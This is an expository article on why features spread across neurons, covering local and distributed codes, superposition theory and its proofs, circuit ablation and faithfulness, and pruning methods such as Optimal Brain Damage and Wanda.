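# Why features spread across neurons make neural networks hard to prune and to turn into formulas

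## What it means to sparsify a network or to extract symbols from it

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple arithmetic steps that use adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights slightly, example after example, until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, a trained network comes with no explanation of what its parts do.

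Sparsifying a network means making most of its weights or activations exactly zero, so that few parts remain to run or study. Extracting symbols from a network means rewriting all or part of it as logical rules, a program or a short equation. Both would be fairly easy if each part of the network had one job, but in an ordinary trained network, information about one thing is usually spread across many units, and each of those units also helps carry information about other things.

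### The network as an equation

The plainest kind of network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). With one hidden layer it computes

y = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is a list of input numbers and y a list of outputs. W₁ is a table of weights with one row per hidden unit, or neuron. Each row produces a weighted sum of the inputs, and b₁ adds a constant to it. A fixed nonlinear function σ then acts on each sum separately, and the result is the neuron's activation. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. W₂ and b₂ combine the activations into the outputs, again by weighted sums. Without σ, W₁ and W₂ would multiply into a single table, and the hidden layer would add nothing.

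The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, and MLPs sit inside them as blocks. A transformer handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. This running list is the residual stream. In every layer two blocks change it by addition. Leaving out a rescaling step, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do, one layer is

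h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the stream as the layer receives it. The attention block, Attn, consists of several attention heads working side by side, and it carries information from one token position to another. The MLP block is the equation above, applied to each position by itself, usually with many more neurons than the stream has numbers.

Because each block only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of its starting values and the outputs of all earlier blocks. An early block can therefore affect a late one without going through the blocks in between. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, treat the stream as a shared channel and the model as a graph of parts that read from it and write to it. Their five main models, with two to four billion weights each, contain between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, but between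 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. A description of such a model can therefore be several hundred times finer if its parts are neurons rather than heads and blocks.

### Local and distributed codes

Here, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, whether or not any single neuron represents it. Suppose a network has to represent four objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. Each neuron is either on (1) or off (0).

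| Object | Four neurons, one per object | Two neurons: "red", "circle" | Two neurons, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1000 | 11 | 11 |
| Red square | 0100 | 10 | 01 |
| Blue circle | 0010 | 01 | 00 |
| Blue square | 0001 | 00 | 10 |

The four-neuron code is local, so one can learn what a neuron stands for by looking at when it is on. A later neuron can pick out any set of objects, such as the red circle and the blue square, by adding up their activations, and the code can show two objects at once. However, every new object requires a new neuron.

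Two neurons can encode four objects, but some codes are easier to read than others. A person can still read the code if one neuron is on for red objects and the other for circles. In the mixed code, the first neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things: it is on for the red circle and the blue square, which share neither colour nor shape. No weighted sum of the two neurons can separate circles from squares in this code. The sums for the two circles (11 and 00) always add up to the same total as the sums for the two squares (01 and 10), so no threshold can put both circles on one side and both squares on the other. The two neurons still identify each object, but recovering its shape takes a further nonlinear step.

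Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, draws this distinction using a larger set of coloured shapes, an example borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Four neurons can represent sixteen of these shapes if the code is dense enough. Olah argues that the phrase "distributed representation" has covered two different strategies. One builds objects out of independent features, and the other, superposition (the subject of the next section), represents more features than there are neurons. The two strategies compete for the same capacity, and only the first is easy for people to interpret.

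Even the readable two-neuron code does not specify which colour goes with which shape. When a red square and a blue circle appear together, both neurons turn on, just as they do for a red circle. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call this the binding problem in *Distributed Representations*.

Researchers who examine a trained network don't know in advance how its neurons encode features. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) point out in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* that if any group of neurons might jointly carry a feature, every group is a candidate. The number of groups doubles with each added neuron, so thirty neurons form more than a billion groups.

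### Why researchers wanted distributed codes

In the 1980s, connectionists, who modelled thought with networks rather than with symbols and rules, saw spreading features across neurons as an advantage. Hinton and colleagues define a distributed representation as one in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities.

Part of the appeal was capacity. Their worked case is a network that goes from the spelling of a word to its meaning, where a meaning is a set of small semantic elements. Each middle unit switches on for a whole set of w words and supports every element that occurs in any of their meanings. An element comes on only if all u active middle units support it. The danger is an element that does not belong to the word but happens to get support from every unit. If each element occurs in a fraction p of all words, the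 chance of this is

f = [1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹]ᵘ

since (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹ is the chance that none of a unit's other words contains the element. Take ten active units per word and forty words per unit, so that there is only one middle unit for every four words. With p at 1%, f is about 1.3 in 100,000. With p at 10% it is 85%, and the code is useless. Sharing units is nearly free as long as the things represented are rare, a condition that comes back throughout the later research. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, give the general count: with N parameters, a local scheme can distinguish a number of input regions proportional to N, while a distributed one can distinguish up to 2ᵏ, where k is the number of units active at once.

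Distributed codes also generalise automatically. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the connections from the units in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of those units, so the network's estimate of whether gorillas like onions shifts too. With one unit per animal, this generalisation would have to be built in.

Networks that spread features across neurons also tolerate damage. Hinton and colleagues trained a network with 20 middle units on 20 words until it was right 99.9% of the time, then removed one middle unit. The error rate rose slightly for several words, but no word was lost entirely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those it produced exactly the meaning of another word. This robustness makes it hard to find out what a unit does by removing it, because no single item goes missing.

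Smolensky (1988) hypothesized in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that if concepts are patterns over many units and each unit belongs to many patterns, then a complete, formal and precise description will generally be workable only at the level of the units. Descriptions in terms of concepts would be incomplete, informal or imprecise. His hypothesis was about human intuition, and others still extracted rules from networks in the following decade. But it fairly describes a difficulty with extracting symbols from a network, which is that the rules may have to leave something out.

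### Four things a person may want

People simplify networks with different goals. An engineer may want a smaller model that takes less memory or runs faster at nearly the same accuracy. A researcher may want a list of features, to know what the network represents. Another goal is a circuit, a small part of the computation that is enough to reproduce one behaviour. The most demanding goal is an equation or a set of rules that someone could write down and reason about.

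Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. The mixed code above is half the size of the local one but much harder to read, so a smaller model may be harder to understand. A list of features does not explain how the features interact, and Barez and colleagues call features "units of analysis rather than complete explanations".

Researchers can find a circuit that matters a great deal to a behaviour and still learn little about how the model produces that behaviour in particular. Li and Subramani looked for circuits on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each example, they took the 10% of parts with the highest estimated importance, and they defined a task's circuit as the parts that recurred in at least half the examples. When the parts were attention heads and MLP blocks, and with the first of their two ways of estimating importance, the task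 circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. Yet switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off the circuits of other tasks. Circuits of single neurons were far more specific to their task, but they covered a median of just 3.9% of each example's circuit.

The MLP formula with its weights filled in is already an exact equation, but it is useless as an explanation because a block with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 neurons has four million weights in W₁ alone. People want a short equation in quantities they can name, but shorter equations are usually less accurate. A short formula may also match the network's outputs on the tested inputs even if the network computes them by quite different steps.

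Sometimes one result serves both interpretability and efficiency. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cuts the circuit for a single task out of a language model and uses it as a smaller, faster model for that task.

### Two kinds of sparsity

A network can be sparse in its weights or in its activations. Weight sparsity is the share of weights that are exactly zero. Activation sparsity is the share of neurons that are inactive on a given input. For example, two layers might each have four inputs and four ReLU neurons, with no biases. In layer A, each neuron receives one input, with weight 1. In layer B, every neuron receives all four inputs, with weights (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1).

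| Layer | Zero weights | Activations on input (1, 1, 1, 1) | Activations on input (1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 16 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 0 of 16 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Layer A has a weight sparsity of 75% and Layer B has no zero weights, regardless of the input. On the first input, all of Layer A's neurons are active, while three of Layer B's four neurons are inactive. On the second input, these activity levels are reversed.

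A zero weight stays zero for every input, so it can save storage and leaves one fewer connection to trace. A neuron that is silent on one input needs no explanation for that input, but it can't simply be deleted because the next input may need it. Activation sparsity is based on a guess that only a small fraction of the possible factors are relevant to any given observation, which Bengio and colleagues list among their general assumptions.

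### Ablation and faithfulness

To find out whether a part of a network matters, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its activation with another value, run the rest of the network as usual, and see what changes. The simplest replacement is zero, but this can do more damage than intended. For example, if a neuron's activation is always between 4.9 and 5.1, it carries almost no information about the input, but later layers have adapted to a constant of about 5, so setting it to zero disrupts them. Mean ablation instead uses the neuron's average over a reference set of inputs, here 5, and so removes only what the neuron conveys about the particular input. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* compares the two methods and finds zero ablation too aggressive, because the extracted model needed more components to keep working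 when it was used.

Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean can give the neuron a value it never normally takes. For example, a neuron that is at 0 for half of all inputs and at 10 for the rest has a mean of 5. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which relies on mean ablation, acknowledges the criticism that this method can push a model outside its normal range of states and affect measured performance unpredictably. The paper judges this drawback acceptable, partly because stricter tests proved much harder to pass.

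A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it ruins the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Barez and colleagues measure sufficiency by dividing the circuit's score on its own by the full model's score, so a circuit that scores 81% when the full model scores 90% gets 0.9. They say that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

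Faithfulness is a broader measure of how closely any extracted account reproduces what the original network computes. Researchers test a rule set or formula by comparing its outputs with the network's on new inputs. They usually test a circuit by checking whether it performs about as well alone as the full model does. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) applied such a test to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. These heads complete sentences like "After Ann and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. The paper's criteria supported its explanation of how the heads do this but also pointed to gaps in it.

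A faithfulness score can depend on how the test is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) rescored the same circuit using different ablation methods. Ablating individual connections outside the circuit, rather than whole components, gave substantially higher scores. Replacing activations with those from other prompts, rather than with averages, gave lower scores, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. In other cases the choice of method hardly matters. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating a handful of attention heads, whether with zeros, means or values matched to the individual prompt, reduced the model's accuracy on off-by-one addition to 0% and brought ordinary addition back to 100%.

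## Why features spread across neurons

Features spread across neurons for several unrelated reasons. In some layers, nothing in the architecture favors aligning a feature with a single neuron. Other layers have fewer neurons than features. Some networks mix features even when they have enough neurons to represent each one separately. A polysemantic neuron looks much the same in all these cases, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that its responses alone do not reveal the cause of the mixing.

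### Layers whose coordinates mean nothing

Suppose one table of weights, A, feeds directly into another, B, with no nonlinear function between them. The output is BAx. Now take any invertible matrix R, and replace A with RA and B with BR⁻¹. Since

(BR⁻¹)(RA) = BA

the output is the same for every input, but the numbers in the middle are completely different. The outputs are equally good for every choice of R, so training for good outputs gives no reason to prefer one.

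For example, let the first middle number show whether a text is in French and the second whether it mentions a dog. A French text without a dog gives (1, 0), and an English text with one gives (0, 1). If R rotates these vectors by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each number now depends on both features, so both units look polysemantic. But the two features are still at right angles, and rotating back recovers them exactly.

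*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, and extends it to the residual stream. Blocks read from and write to the stream by weighted sums, so one could rotate the whole stream and adjust every block to match, leaving aside the rescaling step. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, concludes that it makes no sense to call the coordinates neurons in such places.

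A nonlinear function applied neuron by neuron removes most of this freedom. For example, a ReLU turns the weighted sums (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. A rotation before the ReLU therefore can't be undone by rotating back afterward. The only changes of coordinates that have the same effect before or after the ReLU are reordering the neurons and multiplying each one by a positive number, and neither mixes one neuron with another.

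Elhage and colleagues use the term "privileged basis" for coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way. The neurons of an MLP block form such a basis. Training somewhat favors aligning features with these neurons, because a neuron that receives a single feature can apply its threshold to that feature alone, but other pressures can outweigh this advantage.

### Three features in two neurons

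Rotation can't give each feature its own neuron when there are more features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues represent each feature as a direction in the space of activations. The activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. Storing more features than neurons along overlapping directions is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that an active feature changes the value read for another.

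Take three directions spaced 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

These directions are the columns of a table W. If x holds the values of the three features, the two neurons hold h = Wx. We read a feature by multiplying h by that feature's direction entry by entry, adding the products, and applying the ReLU. In this toy example, the only nonlinear function is the ReLU at the readout. The readout for all three features is ReLU(WᵀWx), where WᵀW has 1 on its diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else.

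| Feature values x | Neurons h | Before the ReLU | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.17) | (0.3, 0, −0.3) | (0.3, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly, whatever its value, because the feature's interference with the other two is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two features are both active at 1, the network recovers each as 0.5. The third row is an example from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which the network outputs 0 for two of the three active features. When all three features are equally active, they cancel, and the neurons have the same activations as when no feature is active.

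A better readout could correct the second row but not the last. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions for red, green and blue. If colours can contain at most two of the three, the two numbers determine the colour. Once all three are allowed, a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3) produce the same two numbers, so no readout can distinguish them.

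Neither neuron belongs to a feature. The first goes up with feature 1 and down with features 2 and 3, and the second is all that distinguishes features 2 and 3, so removing it would merge them. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies how features compete for this limited room. Its measure is the capacity of a feature,

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

which is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others and less for one that overlaps with them. In the example each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. The three together use up exactly two neurons, and capacities can never add up to more than the number of neurons.

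### Why rare features make the trade worthwhile

Suppose each of the three features is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the others. If two features get a neuron each and the third is dropped and always read as 0, the expected squared error is p, all of it from the dropped feature. The triangle's squared error is 0 with one active feature, 0.5 with two and 3 with all three, so its expected squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

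If each feature is active 1% of the time, the triangle's error is about 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for dropping a feature. If each is active half the time, the triangle is slightly worse than dropping a feature (0.56 compared with 0.5). Hinton and colleagues' word network depended on rarity in the same way.

The nonlinear readout matters as much as rarity. Shi and colleagues work out an even smaller case, with two features stored in a single number, h = x₁ − x₂. Reading them with ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) makes errors only when both are active, so it becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer. The best linear readout explains exactly half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

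Elhage and colleagues showed that ordinary training produces such arrangements. They generated artificial features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability (its sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They trained small networks of the form ReLU(WᵀWx + b) to reproduce the features, counting errors on important features more heavily. In one experiment, the network had five features and two hidden dimensions. When the features were always active, the two most important ones each got a dimension and the network dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

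The loss explains why. When features are very sparse, most inputs that contain anything contain just one active feature. If that feature has the value 1, the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is interference, and in it a negative overlap costs nothing. A slightly negative bias can cancel small positive overlaps too, at the price of shrinking the readings of active features. In a linear network every overlap costs something, and the gain from an extra feature is never enough to pay for it.

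Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and relative importance of two features in a model with only one dimension to represent them. The best solution changed abruptly between dropping the second feature, having both share the dimension, and giving the dimension to the second feature alone. The researchers cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### What mathematicians have proved since

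*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves parts of this picture for a network almost identical to Elhage and colleagues'. It analyses how much of the loss the network can remove with n hidden neurons when each feature is active with probability p. A linear network, or one without overlaps, removes an amount of order pn. With overlaps and the nonlinear function t³, the best network removes an amount of order pn³, if there are more than n³ features and p is below roughly 1/n³. At ten neurons, that is about a hundred times more, ignoring constants. When features are less rare, the paper's upper and lower bounds don't match, and the proof covers odd powers such as t³ but not the ReLU.

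Ivanitskiy and colleagues kept the ReLU but made the task easier: features are either on or off, and the readout only has to identify which are on. If features switch on at random, suitable directions allow on the order of n / log m of them to be on at once, where n is the number of neurons and m is the number of features. If the readout has to work for every possible combination, the limit for the best-spread directions they study is on the order of √n. With 4,096 neurons and a million features, again ignoring constants, the limit is about 300 features at a time in the random case and 64 in the worst case. So a layer can represent a huge number of features, but any one input can use only a small fraction of them.

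*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that share dimensions because they are related from features that share them because the network is short of space and they rarely occur together. Its example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a separate axis. This arrangement reflects the rules of the two games, and it would be lost if the features were listed as five separate directions. The days of the week may be a real example, since a model might need their cyclic order. Separating all the features to undo superposition therefore risks discarding part of what the network represents.

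### Computing with shared neurons

The networks described so far only store features and read them back. A network can store many features with few neurons, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Computing new features takes far more neurons.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) measured the difference on simple logical tasks. The inputs are features that are on or off, with at most two on at a time. In one family of tasks, the network must produce m outputs in a given order. Each output is the AND of a specified pair of inputs, so it is on only when both inputs are on. In another family, the network must reorder its inputs. Both inputs and outputs can be in superposition.

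The paper's lower bound comes from counting the tasks in a family that one architecture must be able to perform when only its weights change. A million features can be put in 1,000,000! orders, and each order is a separate task that needs different weights. The weights must therefore be able to hold at least log₂(1,000,000!) bits, or about 18.5 million. For m outputs, the requirement is on the order of m log m bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs on the order of m log m weights. If those weights form a fixed number of square matrices, it needs on the order of √(m log m) neurons. For a million outputs, ignoring constants, that is about 20 million weights and 4,500 neurons.

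Allowing mistakes doesn't change the order of these bounds, as long as the network is right on a fixed share of inputs greater than half. Adler and Shavit choose tasks that differ from one another on so many inputs that the task can be identified even from a partly wrong network, much as an error-correcting code lets a message be recovered when some symbols are wrong. The bound also implies that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n² / log n features from such a family.

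Adler and Shavit also built networks that come close to the limit, using on the order of √m log m neurons. When each input feeds only a few outputs, the construction assigns each AND a random set of neurons. Both inputs of the AND feed every neuron in its set, and a bias of −1 means that these neurons activate only if both inputs are on. Averaging over the set gives the output, and a further step removes the small errors that arise where sets overlap. Each output is spread over many neurons and each neuron serves many outputs, even though Adler and Shavit designed the network by hand and know exactly how it works.

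Adler and Shavit conclude that a network can't be pruned below a certain size without losing some of the tasks. They measure that size in bits, so the limit is not a minimum number of nonzero weights. For example, a network that gives every feature its own neuron can reorder a million features with just a million nonzero weights, one per output. But it needs a million neurons rather than thousands, and most of its information lies in the positions of the weights. For large m, the bound does rule out a network that is close to the minimum width and also has nearly all its weights at zero, so very sparse weights may require a wider network.

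The bound also applies to a family of tasks as a whole, so a particular task with a simple pattern, such as leaving every feature in place, can have a much shorter description. Shi and colleagues therefore caution that applying the bound to pruning requires showing that the model's task fits the bound's assumptions. Adler and Shavit list other limits. They study structured Boolean functions with very few active features, and the resources their construction needs grow exponentially with the number active at once. Their strongest bounds also assume that the order of the outputs matters. If it doesn't, the number of bits required when errors are allowed drops from order m log m to order m.

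*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers the task of computing the AND of every pair among m features. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The paper's solution connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, again with a bias of −1, so that it activates when at least two of its features are on. The average of all the neurons connected to both features in a pair then approximates their AND. Other active features sometimes activate the same neurons, but the average is close to correct if few features are active at once.

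This takes only on the order of √m neurons, up to logarithmic factors, for about m²/2 outputs, even when the input features are themselves in superposition. It doesn't break Adler and Shavit's bound, because the task never changes, so the weights don't have to specify which outputs to compute. Hänni and colleagues also show that, with added layers to clean up errors, a deep network n neurons wide can imitate sparse logical circuits about n^1.5 gates wide.

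These results describe what happens as networks become very large, and may have little bearing on networks of practical size. When every input feature has its own neuron, the width in the theorem grows only as the eighth power of log m, but Shi and colleagues calculate that this is already about 25 billion for a million features. Hänni and colleagues also acknowledge that real features may not be binary or sparse, and that their whole way of looking at the problem "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

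A sufficiently wide layer with purely random weights provably makes every pairwise AND of its input features readable by a weighted sum. A researcher could therefore train a probe (a simple readout for a chosen property) and find the AND of two concepts in a model that never uses it.

Shi and colleagues review a dispute about whether training produces shared computation. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. The network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that the neurons were sharing the computation. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features into one another's targets, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

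Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons on the corrected task. When they used squared error as the loss, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. It handled all of them when the loss was the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. Each feature then used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 features. A small network can therefore learn to spread a computation across neurons, but on this task whether it did so depended on the loss. Squared error had been enough in the storage experiments of Elhage and colleagues.

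### Spread with neurons to spare

Making networks wider may not eliminate polysemantic neurons, because a shortage of neurons is not their only cause. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), as described by Shi and colleagues, studied small models with at least as many neurons as features and found that some neurons still became polysemantic. In this effect, called incidental polysemanticity, random starting weights can push several features towards the same neuron, and noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activations, can then keep them there.

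Such collisions can be common. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises the mathematical result, which is that a constant fraction of features collide even when there are more neurons than features. As a rough calculation, if 1,000 features each settle at random on one of 1,000 neurons, about 63% of them share a neuron with another feature. With 10,000 neurons, about 10% still do, so extra width helps only slowly. A different starting point or a different penalty might help more, since separating these features doesn't harm the network's performance.

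*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a more thorough kind of disorder. The paper calls a representation fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. It compares such representations to spaghetti code, with the same logic copied into many files in slightly different versions.

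Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Since positions are the only inputs, the picture shows everything the network can do. One can also draw each hidden neuron's activation at every position as a picture, to see how the network builds its output step by step.

Kumar and colleagues took several networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing parents from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm altered both the weights and the wiring between generations. One of the evolved networks produced a picture of a skull. The researchers converted it into ordinary layers, then trained a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the skull, starting from random weights and using gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting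 weights in small steps). The two networks' pictures look identical.

The networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patterns, and symmetry seems to appear only at the output. Changing one weight might make the mouth taller or make the skull wink in the evolved network, but it produces meaningless distortions in the trained one. Kumar and colleagues chose which of these changes to display but published the full set.

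Kumar and colleagues doubt that the trained network would look as orderly as the evolved one in rotated coordinates, because many of its patterns are fine-grained and look little like any part of a skull. They also looked at the activations in a different basis, and they changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Only the evolved skull varied in sensible ways.

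The experiment is less informative about the cause. The evolved networks grew from small ones without a fixed target, as people selected the results they found interesting. The trained network had a fixed architecture and one picture to match. Any of these differences could matter, and Kumar and colleagues explicitly avoid blaming gradient descent itself. They do establish that two networks can give the same outputs while only one has an orderly internal structure. A formula that expresses the skull's symmetry once could fit both networks' pictures, but it would misdescribe how the trained network produces its picture.

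### How much of this holds for large models

The argument about basis freedom is algebraic, so it applies to a model of any size, wherever one linear map feeds another. The bounds on storing and computing with shared neurons are theorems, but only for idealised features and tasks. Proofs show that incidental polysemanticity occurs in simplified models, and Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte and colleagues also observed it in trained ones. For large language models, explanations of which of these causes matters, and how much, are still hypotheses.

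Superposition is the best-supported explanation. A language model could plausibly use far more features than it has neurons, and most of those features are rare because few sentences mention any given person or place. Hänni and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, which found that language models represent some two-word phrases on small sets of neurons but not on any single one. Shi and colleagues discuss work by Liu and colleagues (2025), whose toy model predicts that the loss falls in inverse proportion to width when superposition is strong. In real language models, Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But other mechanisms might produce a similar exponent, and the match doesn't show how much of the loss in a given layer comes from interference.

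Researchers also often cite as evidence the many understandable directions that sparse autoencoders find in language models. Hänni and colleagues doubt how strong this evidence is, because a method built to express activations as sums of a few directions will return such directions. Their theorem on random networks also shows that a feature can be readable without the model using it.

There is little evidence that large models compute in superposition the way these constructions do. Adler and Shavit point to later work that found their scheme of assigning each output a set of neurons in small networks trained in the ordinary way, so it is reasonable to look for it in larger ones.

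Kumar and colleagues offer mostly behavioural hints that large models have fractured representations. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got a similar sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Separate mechanisms for the same arithmetic could explain this, but so could a single unreliable mechanism, and only examining the model's internals could show which explanation is right. Despite these causes of spreading, work on tracing circuits, discussed later, has found neurons more usable as units of analysis in language models than the theory of superposition would suggest.

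## Pruning a trained network

The most direct way to simplify a trained network is to delete parts of it and see whether it still works. It often does, and since 1989 researchers have removed more than half of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. But pruning is a poor way to understand a network, because the remaining weights can be as entangled as before.

### The procedure

Pruning removes either single weights or whole units, such as neurons and attention heads. A pruning method scores each candidate by estimating how much worse the network would perform without it. The method sets the lowest-scoring candidates to zero, usually trains the remaining ones further to compensate, and tests the network on new inputs to measure the damage. One-shot methods do this once, while iterative methods repeat the cycle and remove a little more each time.

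Deleting whole units leaves a smaller ordinary network, which runs faster on any computer. Deleting single weights leaves tables full of zeros, which save time only if the software or the chip can skip them. A compromise is to keep two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern that some Nvidia chips can exploit, but this restriction lowers accuracy. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. Its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 60.0% to 54.2% when their method could remove any weights, and to 48.5% with the two-in-four pattern.

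### Scoring the weights

The simplest score is a weight's magnitude, |w|. It rests on the assumption that setting a near-zero weight to zero has little effect.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, derived a score from the training error E itself. If each weight wᵢ changes by a small amount δᵢ, the error changes by about

δE ≈ Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

where the g are first derivatives of the error and the h are second derivatives. At the end of training the error is at a minimum, so the first sum vanishes. Le Cun and colleagues dropped the last sum because it has millions of terms even for a small network. Deleting a weight means δᵢ = −wᵢ, which leaves

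sᵢ = ½ hᵢᵢ wᵢ²

Removing a small weight can raise the network's error more than removing a large one if the error curves much more steeply around the small weight.

"Optimal Brain Damage" tested the score on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten digits. Deleting weights by this score raised the error much less than deleting them by magnitude, and random deletion raised it too much to fit on the same plot. With retraining, about 60% of the weights could be deleted with the error almost unchanged. Without retraining, the scores predicted the rise in error well only for roughly the first 30% of weights deleted, partly because of the sum the paper had dropped.

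Adding the scores of individual weights can underestimate the error from deleting them together when they contribute to the same output. Suppose the output is (w₁ + w₂)x, with both weights at 0.5, an input of 1 and a target of 1. The squared error is zero. Each weight has a score of 0.25, and deleting either one raises the error to 0.25. The scores add up to 0.5, but deleting both weights raises the error to 1. When a network spreads information over many weights, each one can look unimportant even though the network needs them as a group.

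Hassibi and Stork (1992) kept the cross terms in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning*. They compared their method with Optimal Brain Damage and magnitude pruning on a small network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Only their method deleted the correct weights every time.

For a model with billions of weights, second derivatives are expensive. Sun and colleagues' method, Wanda, replaces them with something cheap:

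Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting input j to neuron i, and ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over a sample of text. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.5 on an input that is usually around 10, and a weight of 1 on an input that is usually around 0.1. Magnitude pruning deletes the first weight, which changes the neuron's sum by about 5, while Wanda deletes the second, which changes it by about 0.1. Such large differences between inputs are common in large language models, where a few coordinates take values about 100 times larger than the rest.

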